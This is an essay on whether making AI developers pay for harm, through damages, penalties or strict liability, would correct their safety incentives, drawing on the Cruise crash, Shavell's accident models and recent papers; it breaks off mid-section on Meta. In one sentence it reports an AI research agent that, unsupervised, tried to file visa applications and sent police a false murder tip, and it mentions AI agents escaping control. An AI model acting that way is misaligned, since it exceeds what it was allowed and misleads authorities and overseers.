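# Whether immediate monetary costs of harm could correct technology developers' incentives, and what they would miss

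## What does it mean to make harm an immediate cost to the developer?

A company that builds a new technology decides how much to spend on making it safe, and the strangers it might injure have no say in that decision. One old remedy is to make the company pay when someone gets hurt, through damages, an out-of-court settlement or a government penalty. The money helps the victim, but the larger hope is that the prospect of paying will change what the company does beforehand. Lawyers call this duty to pay for harm *liability*, and in the autumn of 2026 American politicians took it up as a way of governing artificial intelligence. Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* that senators from both parties wanted to expose the makers and users of advanced AI models to civil and criminal liability, to give the companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by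 AI agents acting outside anyone's control. Two weeks later, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) described growing support for strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful.

### One crash and its bills

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise was both the technology's *developer* (the company that builds it) and its *deployer* (the company that puts it to use in a service). The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the taxi then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A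 Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

At that moment the woman had lost a great deal and Cruise had lost nothing. The bills came later. Cruise paid her between $8 million and $12 million, as Mathews (2024) reported in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*. It also paid three fines:

- $112,500 to California, which The Drive, in *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*, broke down as $7,500 for each day that Cruise withheld its video of the crash;
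- $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports;
- $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report.

The fines total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told officials or withheld from them. Cruise paid the settlement for the woman's injuries but no fine for them.

Losing its permits affected Cruise more than the settlement did. Twenty-two days after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise took its cars off the road across the country. It lost its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff, Fortune (2024) reported, and within six months GM had cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion, roughly a hundred times the settlement. The whole cut shouldn't be counted as a cost of the injury,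 because the DMV's grounds included misrepresentation as well as unsafe cars. Cruise had also run up $9.2 billion in pre-tax losses under GM by then, and GM might have trimmed the budget anyway.

### Externalities

Until Cruise paid, the woman's injuries were what economists call a negative *externality*, a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it and that whoever causes it does not pay. Cruise and its passengers had agreed to the rides, but she had not. To *internalise* such a cost is to make whoever causes it bear it.

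The reason for doing so is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company $1 million and would spare strangers $5 million of injuries on average. The testing is plainly worth doing. But a company that will never pay for the injuries saves $1 million by skipping it, and a company that will pay for them loses $4 million by the same choice. Nobody has to order the second company to test. (If the testing cost $8 million instead, that company would skip it and pay for the injuries, and most economists would call this the right result. The aim is enough care, which is usually less than all the care imaginable.)

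In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Weil argues that the root of the policy problem is that training and releasing the most capable AI systems creates risks, some of them catastrophic, for people other than the developers. Weil says the textbook answer is to make the developers bear the cost of those risks.

### What a victim has to prove

In the United States the body of law that hands costs back is tort law, which judges have mostly built up case by case and which differs from state to state. The ordinary claim is for *negligence*, meaning harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what the injured person, the plaintiff, must normally show:

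- *Duty*: the defendant owed the plaintiff some care, as a driver does to people on foot.
- *Breach*: the defendant fell short of it.
- *Causation*: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough that a reasonable person could have foreseen it.
- *Loss*: the plaintiff suffered an injury that courts recognise. Bodily harm and damaged property count. Courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue.

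If the San Francisco case had gone to trial, much of the argument would probably have been about causation, since a human driver hit the woman first.

Of the elements of negligence, breach gives AI developers the most room to avoid liability. Courts treat a broken safety statute, or a departure from industry practice, as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. A developer that follows industry practice is therefore fairly safe. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this with a road accident. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a big car. Similarly, Weil argues, a developer that runs all the usual tests before release will probably owe nothing when someone gets round the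 model's safeguards and uses it for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

*Strict liability* closes that gap by dropping breach from the list. The owner of a pet tiger pays for any injury it causes, however good the cage. Courts apply strict liability only to activities they judge abnormally dangerous. In the leading case, an English one from 1868, the judges held that anyone who keeps a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that this rule fits AI software that breaks out of a sealed test environment rather well. One obstacle is that the activity must not be in common use, and chatbots are already widely used. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more doubtful, noting that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities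 and usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's hands.

Under the partly strict rule for sellers of defective products, the plaintiff must prove the defect but not carelessness. The rule applies to AI only if software counts as a "product". In 2024, courts most often decided that it did not, unless the software was part of a physical thing such as a car.

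Scholars disagree about which liability rule suits AI developers, and the disagreement is as much about benefits as about harms. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence with qualifications, partly because it takes more account of an activity's benefits to outsiders. A developer that pays for every harm but collects only part of the benefit may do too little of something useful. Weil would subsidise the benefits directly and still charge for the harms. That seems right in principle, though it assumes a government can identify which benefits are worth paying for.

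### What the defendant pays

A plaintiff who wins receives *compensatory damages*, which are meant to make up for the loss, including non-financial harm such as pain and suffering. If the defendant behaved especially badly, a jury may add *punitive damages* to punish it. In August 2025, a Florida jury awarded both over a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed one person and badly injured another. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jurors held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages.

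Verdicts like that are rare because the vast majority of viable claims end in a *settlement*, in which the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the case. Settling spares both sides an expensive trial, but it produces no ruling, so the next developer learns little about what the law requires.

Developers pay *penalties* to the government for breaking a rule, whether or not the breach hurt anyone. Damages require a victim and a loss but no rule written in advance, which is much of their appeal when technology changes faster than the rules.

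### The proposal, and four conditions

The proposal is to let companies build what they like and charge them for the harm they cause. The best argument for it is that it doesn't require experts to agree on how large the risks of AI are or when they will arrive. Some experts want severe restrictions on research, while others think restrictions would sacrifice enormous benefits. A legislature that waits for them to agree may wait a long time, and one that picks a side may pick wrongly. But people who disagree about future risks can still agree that someone has already been hurt, and a court can put a figure on the injury.

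Somebody still has to forecast. The developer must guess what its system might do and what that would cost, and then decide how careful to be. The proposal moves the guessing from officials to the company, which knows the system best and now loses money if it guesses too low. I.e. the public needs no theory of AI risk, but the developer had better have one. (Weil's own plan goes further and would charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened, which brings the forecasting back into court.)

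For any of this to work, the cost that follows a harm has to meet four conditions.

The cost has to be monetary. Companies weigh precautions (anything they spend or give up to make harm less likely) against other uses of a budget, and a harm that is never converted into a sum of money does not enter the comparison. Courts can put a price on a broken leg, but they have no claimant and no price for an election distorted by false information. Weil agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law cannot address this kind of harm, though they disagree about much else.

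Someone must be able to trace the harm to the developer. This was easy with Cruise, because one company had built the car, owned it and filmed the crash. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login and the victim never learns that AI was involved, let alone whose. Even a developer can be slow to find out what its system has done. Kahn describes an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder. The company seems to have discovered this only months later, while combing through old logs.

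The cost has to be large enough to change a decision. In June 2024, GM Authority (2024) reported on the California fine of $112,500 and noted that GM was putting another $850 million into Cruise, more than seven thousand times the fine. The amount needed depends on the size of the harm and on how often the developer escapes paying (the algebra is in "When would paying for harm make a developer careful enough?").

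The cost also has to come soon enough to matter to the people making the decisions. The Tesla crash happened in April 2019. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when, as Electrek reported in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, three state attorneys general asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive part. A manager who made a design choice in 2018 could have changed jobs twice by then. Weil fairly replies that companies respond to the liability they *expect*, so a late payment can still influence their decisions if they see it coming. Meeting this condition therefore depends partly on foresight, which varies from person to person.

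A cost that fails any one of these conditions does little to correct the developer's incentives. For example, if no court will put a monetary value on a harm, the developer pays no damages for it, even if the harm is large, prompt, and perfectly traceable.

### Who sees the harm and who sees the cost

A harm that everyone has heard about often costs the responsible company nothing. The scam in Weil's example could be in the newspapers for a week without the developer owing anyone money. A developer can also pay a cost that the public knows little about. Mathews learned of the Cruise settlement from a person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish when the parties had reached it, but whoever approved the payment knew what the crash had cost.

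A developer's incentives depend on the costs its decision-makers see, and publicity matters mainly because it can lead to such costs. In November 2026, a video spread online of a driverless Waymo taxi trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California restricted the company's freeway driving on 11 November, five days after that incident, citing it and an intrusion into a road closure on 5 November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Officials have to learn of a failure before they can act on it, so a company can keep its costs down either by causing less harm or by letting fewer people find out about it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

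Damages are only one of the costs that can follow a harm, and they are among the slowest.

| Cost | Who imposes it | How soon it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended or restricted permit | Licensing agency | Days or weeks: 22 days for Cruise, per the California DMV; under a week for Waymo, per Potter |
| Lost customers | Riders, subscribers, business clients | Days to months, if they hear of the harm and have somewhere else to go |
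| Recall | The company itself or a safety regulator | Weeks: Cruise updated the software in its cars about a month after the crash |
| Higher insurance premiums | Insurer | Usually at the next renewal; from the day of release if the law requires cover, as Weil proposes |
| Penalties | Regulators and prosecutors | Roughly eight to thirteen months for Cruise |
| Damages | The victim, by settlement or through a court | Under eight months for Cruise's settlement, per Mathews; over six years to a verdict against Tesla, per Claims Journal |

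The costs that arrive quickly depend little on how badly anyone was hurt. A suspended permit costs a company the income the permit was earning, and Waymo lost freeway access after a road-closure incident with no injuries or collisions. A recall costs as much as the repair, which may be very little for software. Only damages are based on the victim's loss, and a contested award can take most of a decade. Most AI developers also have no permit to lose. Ramakrishnan calls the US rules on releasing general-purpose AI models "anemic", so the fastest cost in the table, permit suspension, mostly doesn't apply to companies that make chatbots rather than cars.

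## When would paying for harm make a developer careful enough?

If a company has no permit to lose, damages have to provide most of its incentive to be careful. Since the 1970s, economists have had a simple model of when damages make companies careful enough, and much of the argument about AI liability is about whether the model's assumptions hold.

### The accident model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard version. A company chooses how much to spend on precaution, *x*. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as the company spends more, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the last. An accident does harm worth *h*. Society bears both the spending and the harm, so the best level of precaution is the one that minimises

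*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

The second term is the *expected harm*, the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. When the sum of the two terms is at its minimum, the last dollar spent on precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

A company that never pays for accidents minimises only *x*, so it spends nothing. If it must pay *h* for each accident, its expected cost becomes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is the expression society wants to minimise. The company's cheapest choice is therefore also the best one for society. No official has to work out that choice, and the court only has to measure the harm.

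Take a developer that could spend $10 million a year on a precaution, say a team that attacks its models before release. The team would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 5% to 2%. Expected harm falls from $50 million a year to $20 million, so the precaution saves $30 million and costs $10 million. A developer that always pays for harm will buy it, because its total expected cost drops from $50 million to $30 million. (The model accepts the remaining 2% chance if no further precaution is worth its cost.)

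### Care, and how much of the activity

A negligence rule leads to the same level of precaution in a different way. Suppose a court decides that reasonable care means having the team. A developer without one can expect to pay $50 million a year in damages, so it hires the team for $10 million and then owes nothing, even if an accident happens.

A court applying strict liability needs to know only the size of the harm, while a court applying negligence must also find out what the developer did, what else it could have done, and how much each option would have reduced the risk. Courts therefore leave out of the negligence standard any precaution they cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An AI equivalent might be how carefully engineers investigated a strange test result before deciding that it was harmless. Strict liability gives the developer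 a reason to investigate carefully even if nobody could prove that it hadn't.

A bigger difference between negligence and strict liability is how much of the activity takes place. The careful developer still causes $20 million of expected harm a year, and under negligence it pays for none of it. Suppose running the system is worth $25 million a year to the developer and its customers together. Under negligence the developer compares that $25 million with the $10 million it spends on precaution, and runs the system. But the full cost, including expected harm, is $30 million, so society loses $5 million a year. Under strict liability the developer bears the full $30 million, so it either drops the system or keeps it for uses that are worth more.

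*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) illustrates this with taxis. Under a negligence rule, if every driver takes due care, taxi firms owe nothing to the pedestrians they still hit. Fares then leave out the cost of those injuries, so rides are too cheap and people take too many. Strict liability raises the fare by the expected cost of the injuries, and demand falls. For an AI developer, the counterpart of the number of rides would be the number of users, the number of agents running at once, and the kinds of work customers hand over to them. A court applying negligence could in principle call the release itself careless, but courts mostly judge how a company carried out an activity, not how much of it the company did. Shavell suggests this may be because courts would find it hard to work out the right amount.

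A legal rule exempts activities in common use, such as chatbots, from strict liability. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, considers this rule a mistake, and the taxi argument supports him. The damage done by too much activity grows with the harm that careful companies still cause, whether the activity is rare or common. If anything, that remaining harm adds up more when the activity is common.

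Strict liability works less well when victims can protect themselves. A business that expects full compensation for any hack has less reason to patch its software. Courts can partly fix this by refusing to compensate careless victims. Even then, victims who take due care have no reason to limit how often they expose themselves to the risk. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based only on the care each side takes can lead both sides to the right level of activity. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it matters more to control. When an AI system injures people who never used it, that is probably the developer's.

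### When some harms escape payment

The analysis so far assumes that every harm leads to a payment, but many won't, such as the AI-assisted theft of a bank login. If only one harm in five leads to a payment, the precaution still prevents $30 million of expected harm a year, but it saves the developer only $6 million and costs $10 million, so the developer skips it. That leaves the developer $4 million a year better off and its victims $24 million worse off, even after the compensation some of them receive. In this example, the developer would have to pay for at least one harm in three to recover the cost of the precaution.

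In theory, negligence does slightly better. In the simple model, a careless developer is liable for every accident, including those that would have happened even with the precaution. Hiring the team therefore saves it a fifth of $50 million, or $10 million, which is exactly what the team costs. But real courts ask whether the accident would have happened without the carelessness. A court that could always tell would not hold the developer liable for accidents that would have happened anyway, and the saving would fall back to $6 million.

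The standard repair is to raise the damages. Let *q* be the chance that a harm leads to payment, and *D* the sum the developer then pays. The developer now minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*qD*

This matches society's expression when *qD* = *h*, so the right award is *D* = *h*/*q*. Polinsky and Shavell set out this rule in *Punitive Damages*, a 1998 article. If the developer pays for one harm in five, it should pay five times the harm each time it pays. Here that means $5 billion, of which $1 billion compensates the victims and $4 billion is punitive.

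| What the developer faces | Yearly expected cost without the precaution | Yearly expected cost with it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 billion for every harm | $50 million | $10 million + $20 million = $30 million | Yes |
| Pays $1 billion for one harm in five | $10 million | $10 million + $4 million = $14 million | No |
| Pays $5 billion for one harm in five | $50 million | $10 million + $20 million = $30 million | Yes |

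An award of $2 billion would have been enough to make this precaution worth taking for the developer. It would not have been enough for one that cost $20 million a year and prevented the same $30 million of harm, because the developer would save only $12 million in expected damages by taking it. With the full multiple, the developer would save money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

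Juries punish bad behaviour, but the formula *h*/*q* does not take it into account. Under the formula, a company would owe nothing extra for doing something outrageous in full public view, but might owe a great deal for an honest mistake that was hard to trace. In the Tesla Autopilot case, the total award was about 5.7 times the compensatory part, which would be the right multiple if roughly 18% of comparable harms led to payment. That rate seems low for fatal crashes, which are hard to hide, although a company can dispute its software's role in a crash more easily than it can hide the crash.

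Nobody really knows *q*, because no court has seen the harms that escape liability. If a court assumes *q* is one in five when it is actually one in two, a $5 billion award would lead the developer to spend up to $75 million a year to prevent $30 million of harm, or to give up a useful product.

The developer can also change *q* by hiding things, and the multiplier makes hiding more profitable. Consider a developer without the precaution that finds a way to halve its chance of paying, from 20% to 10%. With ordinary damages this is worth $5 million a year. With damages multiplied by five it is worth $25 million. A legal system that used the multiplier would need separate penalties for concealment, along the lines of Cruise's fines. (And a $5 billion award deters only a company that could pay it, which is a problem for "What if the harm is larger than the company can pay?")

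### When the developer thinks the risk is small

Underestimating a risk has the same effect on a developer's decision as escaping payment. Suppose a developer would pay for every harm but believes the risk is a tenth of its true size. It would expect the $10 million precaution to save it $3 million a year, so it wouldn't buy the precaution.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model this kind of disagreement in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In their model, a single developer can sell an AI system to households over two periods. The system may harm every household, including those that never bought it, and the harm grows with the number of users. Nobody knows how harmful it is. In the first period, the developer can release it to everyone or only to a sample of users, and a larger sample is more likely to produce useful information. In the second period, the developer decides whether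 to sell it to everyone or withdraw it.

Suppose a regulator charges the developer for whatever harm the system does to the households. If the developer and society hold the same beliefs about the risk, the developer's profit rises and falls exactly with social welfare, so it tests, releases and withdraws systems as a well-meaning planner would. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects a smaller bill than society does and releases systems that society would hold back. A developer that is certain its system is harmless always releases it, and applying the multiplier to the charge doesn't change that decision because the developer expects to owe nothing.

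How much this matters depends on who is right about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by society's beliefs and assume that developers are never more worried than society is. But a developer might be less worried because it knows its system better. Its confidence then reflects information that the regulator lacks, which is what makes charging for actual harm attractive. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability does well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree.

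Their evidence that developers are too optimistic is weak. They point out that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, while Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed such fears. This shows that experts disagree, but not that companies tend to be too optimistic. Their quotation from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more relevant. He expects serious near-term problems with cybersecurity and biology and still thinks the only way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn".

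An obvious fix is to collect the money beforehand, as a tax on expected harm, using the regulator's estimate of the risk. An optimist then can't talk itself into a smaller bill. This deals with most of the trouble over the final release, but it goes wrong over testing. The value of a test depends on what one expects it to show. An optimistic developer expects good news, followed by permission to sell to everyone, so it sees more value in the test than society does and runs it on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would have to add a surcharge that depended on how optimistic the developer was. (The tax also needs a correction for any harm the developer expects to suffer itself, which depends on the same beliefs.)

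The regulator can't observe developers' beliefs and can't learn them reliably by asking. A pessimist pays less than an optimist under the corrected tax, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist. If the regulator instead charges everyone the same rate, the size of the test will be right only on average.

What does work in the model is to control numbers instead of prices, in two stages:

1. The regulator compares the system's expected harm with its benefits. If the harm is low enough, the developer may release to everyone. Otherwise it may sell only to a limited number of test users, and the regulator sets the limit where the information from one more user is just worth the harm that user's copy might do.
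2. The regulator looks at the results and either approves a full release or orders the system withdrawn.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants to sell at least as many copies as the limit allows, and all end up selling exactly that number. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could do equally well if it took all the revenue of any developer that strayed from the right number of users. Under either policy, the regulator has to know the right number.

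The regulator needs a good estimate of the risk, and the harm has to appear during the test. In the model, short-run harm equals long-run harm plus random noise, which leaves out any harm that takes ten years to appear. Withdrawal also has to be possible. If a release cannot be undone, the best policy is a single decision at the start to allow or forbid it. The paper's example of a voluntary limited release is Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, but the company chose the limits and no regulator decided what came next.

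### Who in the supply chain should pay

The discussion so far has assumed that one company builds the system, runs it and pays for the harm, but AI usually reaches the public through at least two companies. A travel agency might rent a language model from a developer, use it in a customer-service chatbot, and then find that the chatbot has been giving customers bad legal advice about cancellations.

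*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one developer and several competing deployers. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each deployer over a fee for the model. The deployers can add their own safety training. Only the deployers lose money when something goes wrong, but the developer still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

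The developer can't charge enough, though. Suppose extra training would cost it $6 million and save ten travel agencies $1 million each. The training is worth doing because it saves $10 million in total. If bargaining gives the developer half of that saving, it collects only $5 million and doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off paying for the training together, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore spend less than would maximise the industry's profits, even ignoring uncompensated harm to the public. Deployers, by contrast, generally spend too much by that measure, because a firm with lower costs takes business from its rivals.

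In Tsoy's model, moving liability from an agency to the developer doesn't change how much either invests if the total liability stays the same. If the law shifts $2 million of expected accident costs to the developer, the developer raises its fee by $2 million and the agency's total costs stay the same. Adding *new* liability, for harm that nobody was paying for, has two opposing effects on investment. It makes accidents more expensive, which makes safety training more worthwhile, but it also reduces what the business as a whole earns, which lowers the return on improving it. Investment rises if training can prevent most of the newly charged accidents, and may fall if it can't.

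This reasoning applies only to the lower-impact errors Tsoy considers, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer as a model trains on more safety data. The paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and there is no good reason to assume that more safety data would reduce them in the same way.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) finds that who pays for harm matters a great deal. It considers a professional, such as a doctor, who asks an AI system whether to go ahead with a risky treatment. The system sometimes hallucinates, giving a confident, plausible answer based on false information. The doctor can spend time checking the answer, which catches some hallucinations but not all. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the doctor can't see whether it has.

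If the operator (here the doctor) is liable, she checks exactly when checking is worth the trouble, because she bears the whole cost of a mistake. But the developer invests nothing in improving the system, because it owes no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that its customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, though still less than would be ideal. But the doctor's choices are distorted, because following the system's advice also makes the developer pay for any harm. Usually she checks too little and chooses too many risky treatments. However, a doctor who fears for her reputation, and knows that she won't bother to check, may avoid the AI system altogether.

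Which side should pay depends on how reliable the technology already is. Operator liability can be better only where it gets people to check the system's output and the checking is worth doing. Once a system is reliable enough that nobody would check it under either rule, developer liability is better, because it at least gets the developer to invest. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the harm is five times the operator's gain and a check catches 80% of hallucinations. In that case, operator liability is better when the system is reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time, and developer liability is better above that. The percentages mean little outside the example, but they illustrate how the case for charging the developer gets stronger as models improve. It should also be stronger wherever customers leave AI agents to work unattended, because operator liability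 works by getting people to check.

A compromise is to make the operator pay unless she checked, in which case the developer pays. This leads to more checking, but some of it is wasted because people will check just to have a record of it. Courts would also need proof that the check took place, and sometimes of what it found.

Tsoy and De Chiara and colleagues seem to disagree about whether it matters who pays, mostly because their buyers have different information. Tsoy's deployers know how safe the model is before they agree a fee, so even if they pay for the harm, the fee can give the developer a reason to make the model safer. De Chiara and colleagues' doctor doesn't know how safe the product is, but they show that if she did, operator liability would also give the developer the right incentive. Shavell described the same problem with restaurants in 1980. Diners who know the average risk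 of food poisoning, but not the risk at any particular restaurant, won't pay extra for a clean kitchen, so no restaurant has a reason to keep one. AI customers are probably somewhere in between. They can compare models on public tests, but a rare and serious failure is much harder to spot before buying. For failures of that kind, exempting the developer from liability looks like a mistake.

### What the result depends on

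Payment for harm leads to the right amount of precaution only under these assumptions:

- Damages equal the victims' whole loss, including the parts that courts find hard to price.
- Every harm leads to payment, or the court multiplies the damages by the right amount.
- The company has enough money to pay.
- The developer's estimate of the risk matches society's, or is better.
- The developer treats a 2% chance of losing $1 billion as a cost of $20 million, and doesn't shrug it off because the bill will come years later (the subject of "Does it matter how soon the cost arrives and who notices it?").
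- Whoever pays can either take the precaution or see whether someone else has taken it, and reward them for it.
- Victims can do little to prevent the harm, or courts refuse to compensate the careless ones.
- Under negligence, the court can identify the right precaution and find out whether the developer took it.
- Under strict liability, the developer also collects most of the benefit of its activity, or a subsidy makes up the difference.

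## Does it matter how soon the cost arrives and who notices it?

In the accident model, a developer that skips a precaution pays for the accident immediately. In practice, payment comes later, and a company would rather owe $1 billion in ten years than today because it can invest the money in the meantime.

Take the developer that could save $30 million a year in expected damages by spending $10 million a year on a team to attack its models. Suppose it pays each award ten years after the harm and could earn 12% a year by investing its money elsewhere. A saving *S* that arrives after *T* years, discounted at a yearly rate *r*, is worth *S*/(1 + *r*)^*T* today. Here that is $30 million divided by about 3.1, or $9.7 million, which is less than the team costs, so the developer no longer hires it. The victims are hurt just as soon and just as badly, and then have to wait for their money.

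| Delay before payment | Value today at 5% a year | At 12% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30.0 million | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| 2 years | $27.2 million | $23.9 million | $19.2 million |
| 5 years | $23.5 million | $17.0 million | $9.8 million |
| 10 years | $18.4 million | $9.7 million | $3.2 million |

At 12% a year, the team stops paying for itself if the delay is longer than about nine years and eight months. For a start-up whose investors expect 25% a year, the limit is just under five years, which is less time than the Tesla Autopilot case took to reach a verdict.

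If the defendant owes interest from the day of the harm, at the same rate it uses for discounting, delay no longer reduces the present cost of the award. A $1 billion award grows to $3.1 billion over ten years, which is worth $1 billion now. Interest that starts only when the court rules makes a long appeal expensive but doesn't offset the delay before the ruling.

### People who leave before the bill comes

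Interest doesn't help if the person who skipped the precaution has left, because a successor faces the larger bill. The model treats the developer as one person who both saves the money and pays the damages, but in a real company these are often different people. If the manager who sets the safety budget has a 15% chance of leaving each year, she has about a one in five chance of still being there in ten years. If she cares only about costs that arrive while she is there, the $9.7 million saving is worth about $1.9 million to her.

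Founders and early investors can sell their shares before the harm leads to lawsuits. They then escape the cost unless buyers foresee the lawsuits and pay less for the shares. Sellers usually know more than buyers about what is coming.

There is decent evidence that executives sacrifice the long run for the short run. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if the company lost a little value. To make earnings look smoother, 78% said they would give up some value. The questions were hypothetical, but the executives had no obvious reason to make themselves look worse than they are.

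Safety work, like maintenance, is easy to cut because the spending shows up in this quarter's accounts and the accident it prevents never does. The survey's findings probably apply well to listed companies like Google and Meta, but less well to a privately owned AI developer, which has no quarterly target to meet, although a race to release the next model might have much the same effect. That difference may not last, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026).

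### Costs that people know about and ignore

Even a prompt cost may not affect a decision if the person deciding doesn't have it in mind. American shops normally show prices without sales tax and add the tax at the till. For three weeks in 2006, Chetty, Looney and Kroft added tags showing the price with the 7.375% tax to about 750 products, including cosmetics and deodorants, at a supermarket in northern California. *Salience and Taxation* (2009) reports that demand for the tagged products fell by about 8%, compared with sales of other products in the same shop and sales at two other shops.

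The tags didn't change what anyone paid, and most customers the researchers surveyed already knew which goods were taxed. They just weren't thinking about the tax when they picked up the deodorant. Chetty and colleagues similarly found that drinkers responded more to state alcohol taxes included in the shelf price than to those added at the till.

This doesn't carry over directly to a company choosing a safety budget. A shopper who ignores the tax loses a few cents, while a company can lose millions and employs accountants and lawyers to notice. But the department that makes the product may not be the one that pays for the harm. If damages come out of a central legal budget, the product team sees the cost of delaying a release but not the cost of the lawsuits that the delay would avoid. Its engineers know that people sue, much as the shoppers knew about the tax. Charging expected damages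 to the product team's budget would be like introducing the new price tags, but nobody seems to have run that experiment.

### Likely punishments and large ones

Criminologists have studied for decades whether people respond more to the chance of punishment or to its severity. Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed this research several times, concludes in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the chance of getting caught matters much more.

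Two of the studies he discusses illustrate the difference. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third conviction could mean 25 years to life in prison. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The people with two strikes faced a far longer sentence, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower, a modest difference for such a severe threat. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied Buenos Aires, where police began guarding Jewish institutions around the clock after a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in 1994. Car theft fell by about three-quarters on the guarded blocks, although the sentence for stealing a car hadn't changed.

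The standard correction for harms that escape payment is to charge *h*/*q* for the rest, where *h* is the harm and *q* is the probability that the developer has to pay. In theory, a developer that pays $5 billion for one harm in five would then be as careful as one that pays $1 billion every time. Nagin's review suggests that the rare, large payment would deter less, if companies respond as individual offenders do.

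But the size of a penalty may matter more to companies than to car thieves. Harsher punishment for a thief usually adds years to the end of a prison sentence, and an impatient person gives little weight to years so far off. A company that owes $5 billion instead of $1 billion owes the extra $4 billion on the same day as the rest. It also has staff who can calculate the expected cost of a risk. The finding about certainty probably applies best to companies when payment is so unlikely that a busy executive treats the risk as zero.

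The evidence that speed matters in itself is mixed. In Hawaii, a judge began sending people on probation to jail for a few days as soon as they failed or missed a drug test, instead of giving them a long sentence after many failures. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reported a randomised trial of the programme with 493 people. Over a year, police arrested 21% of those in the programme for new crimes, against 47% of those on ordinary probation. However, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on about 1,500 people in four other states and found no overall difference in reoffending. The Hawaiian programme also made punishment more certain, so its results don't isolate the effect of speed.

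### Meta's bills

Meta, which owns Facebook, is the largest recent example of a technology company paying late for harm. In 2014, a personality quiz on Facebook began collecting data about the people who took it and their friends. The data, from as many as 87 million profiles, went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used it to aim advertisements at voters in the 2016 election. A whistleblower made this public in 2018, and the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion the next year.

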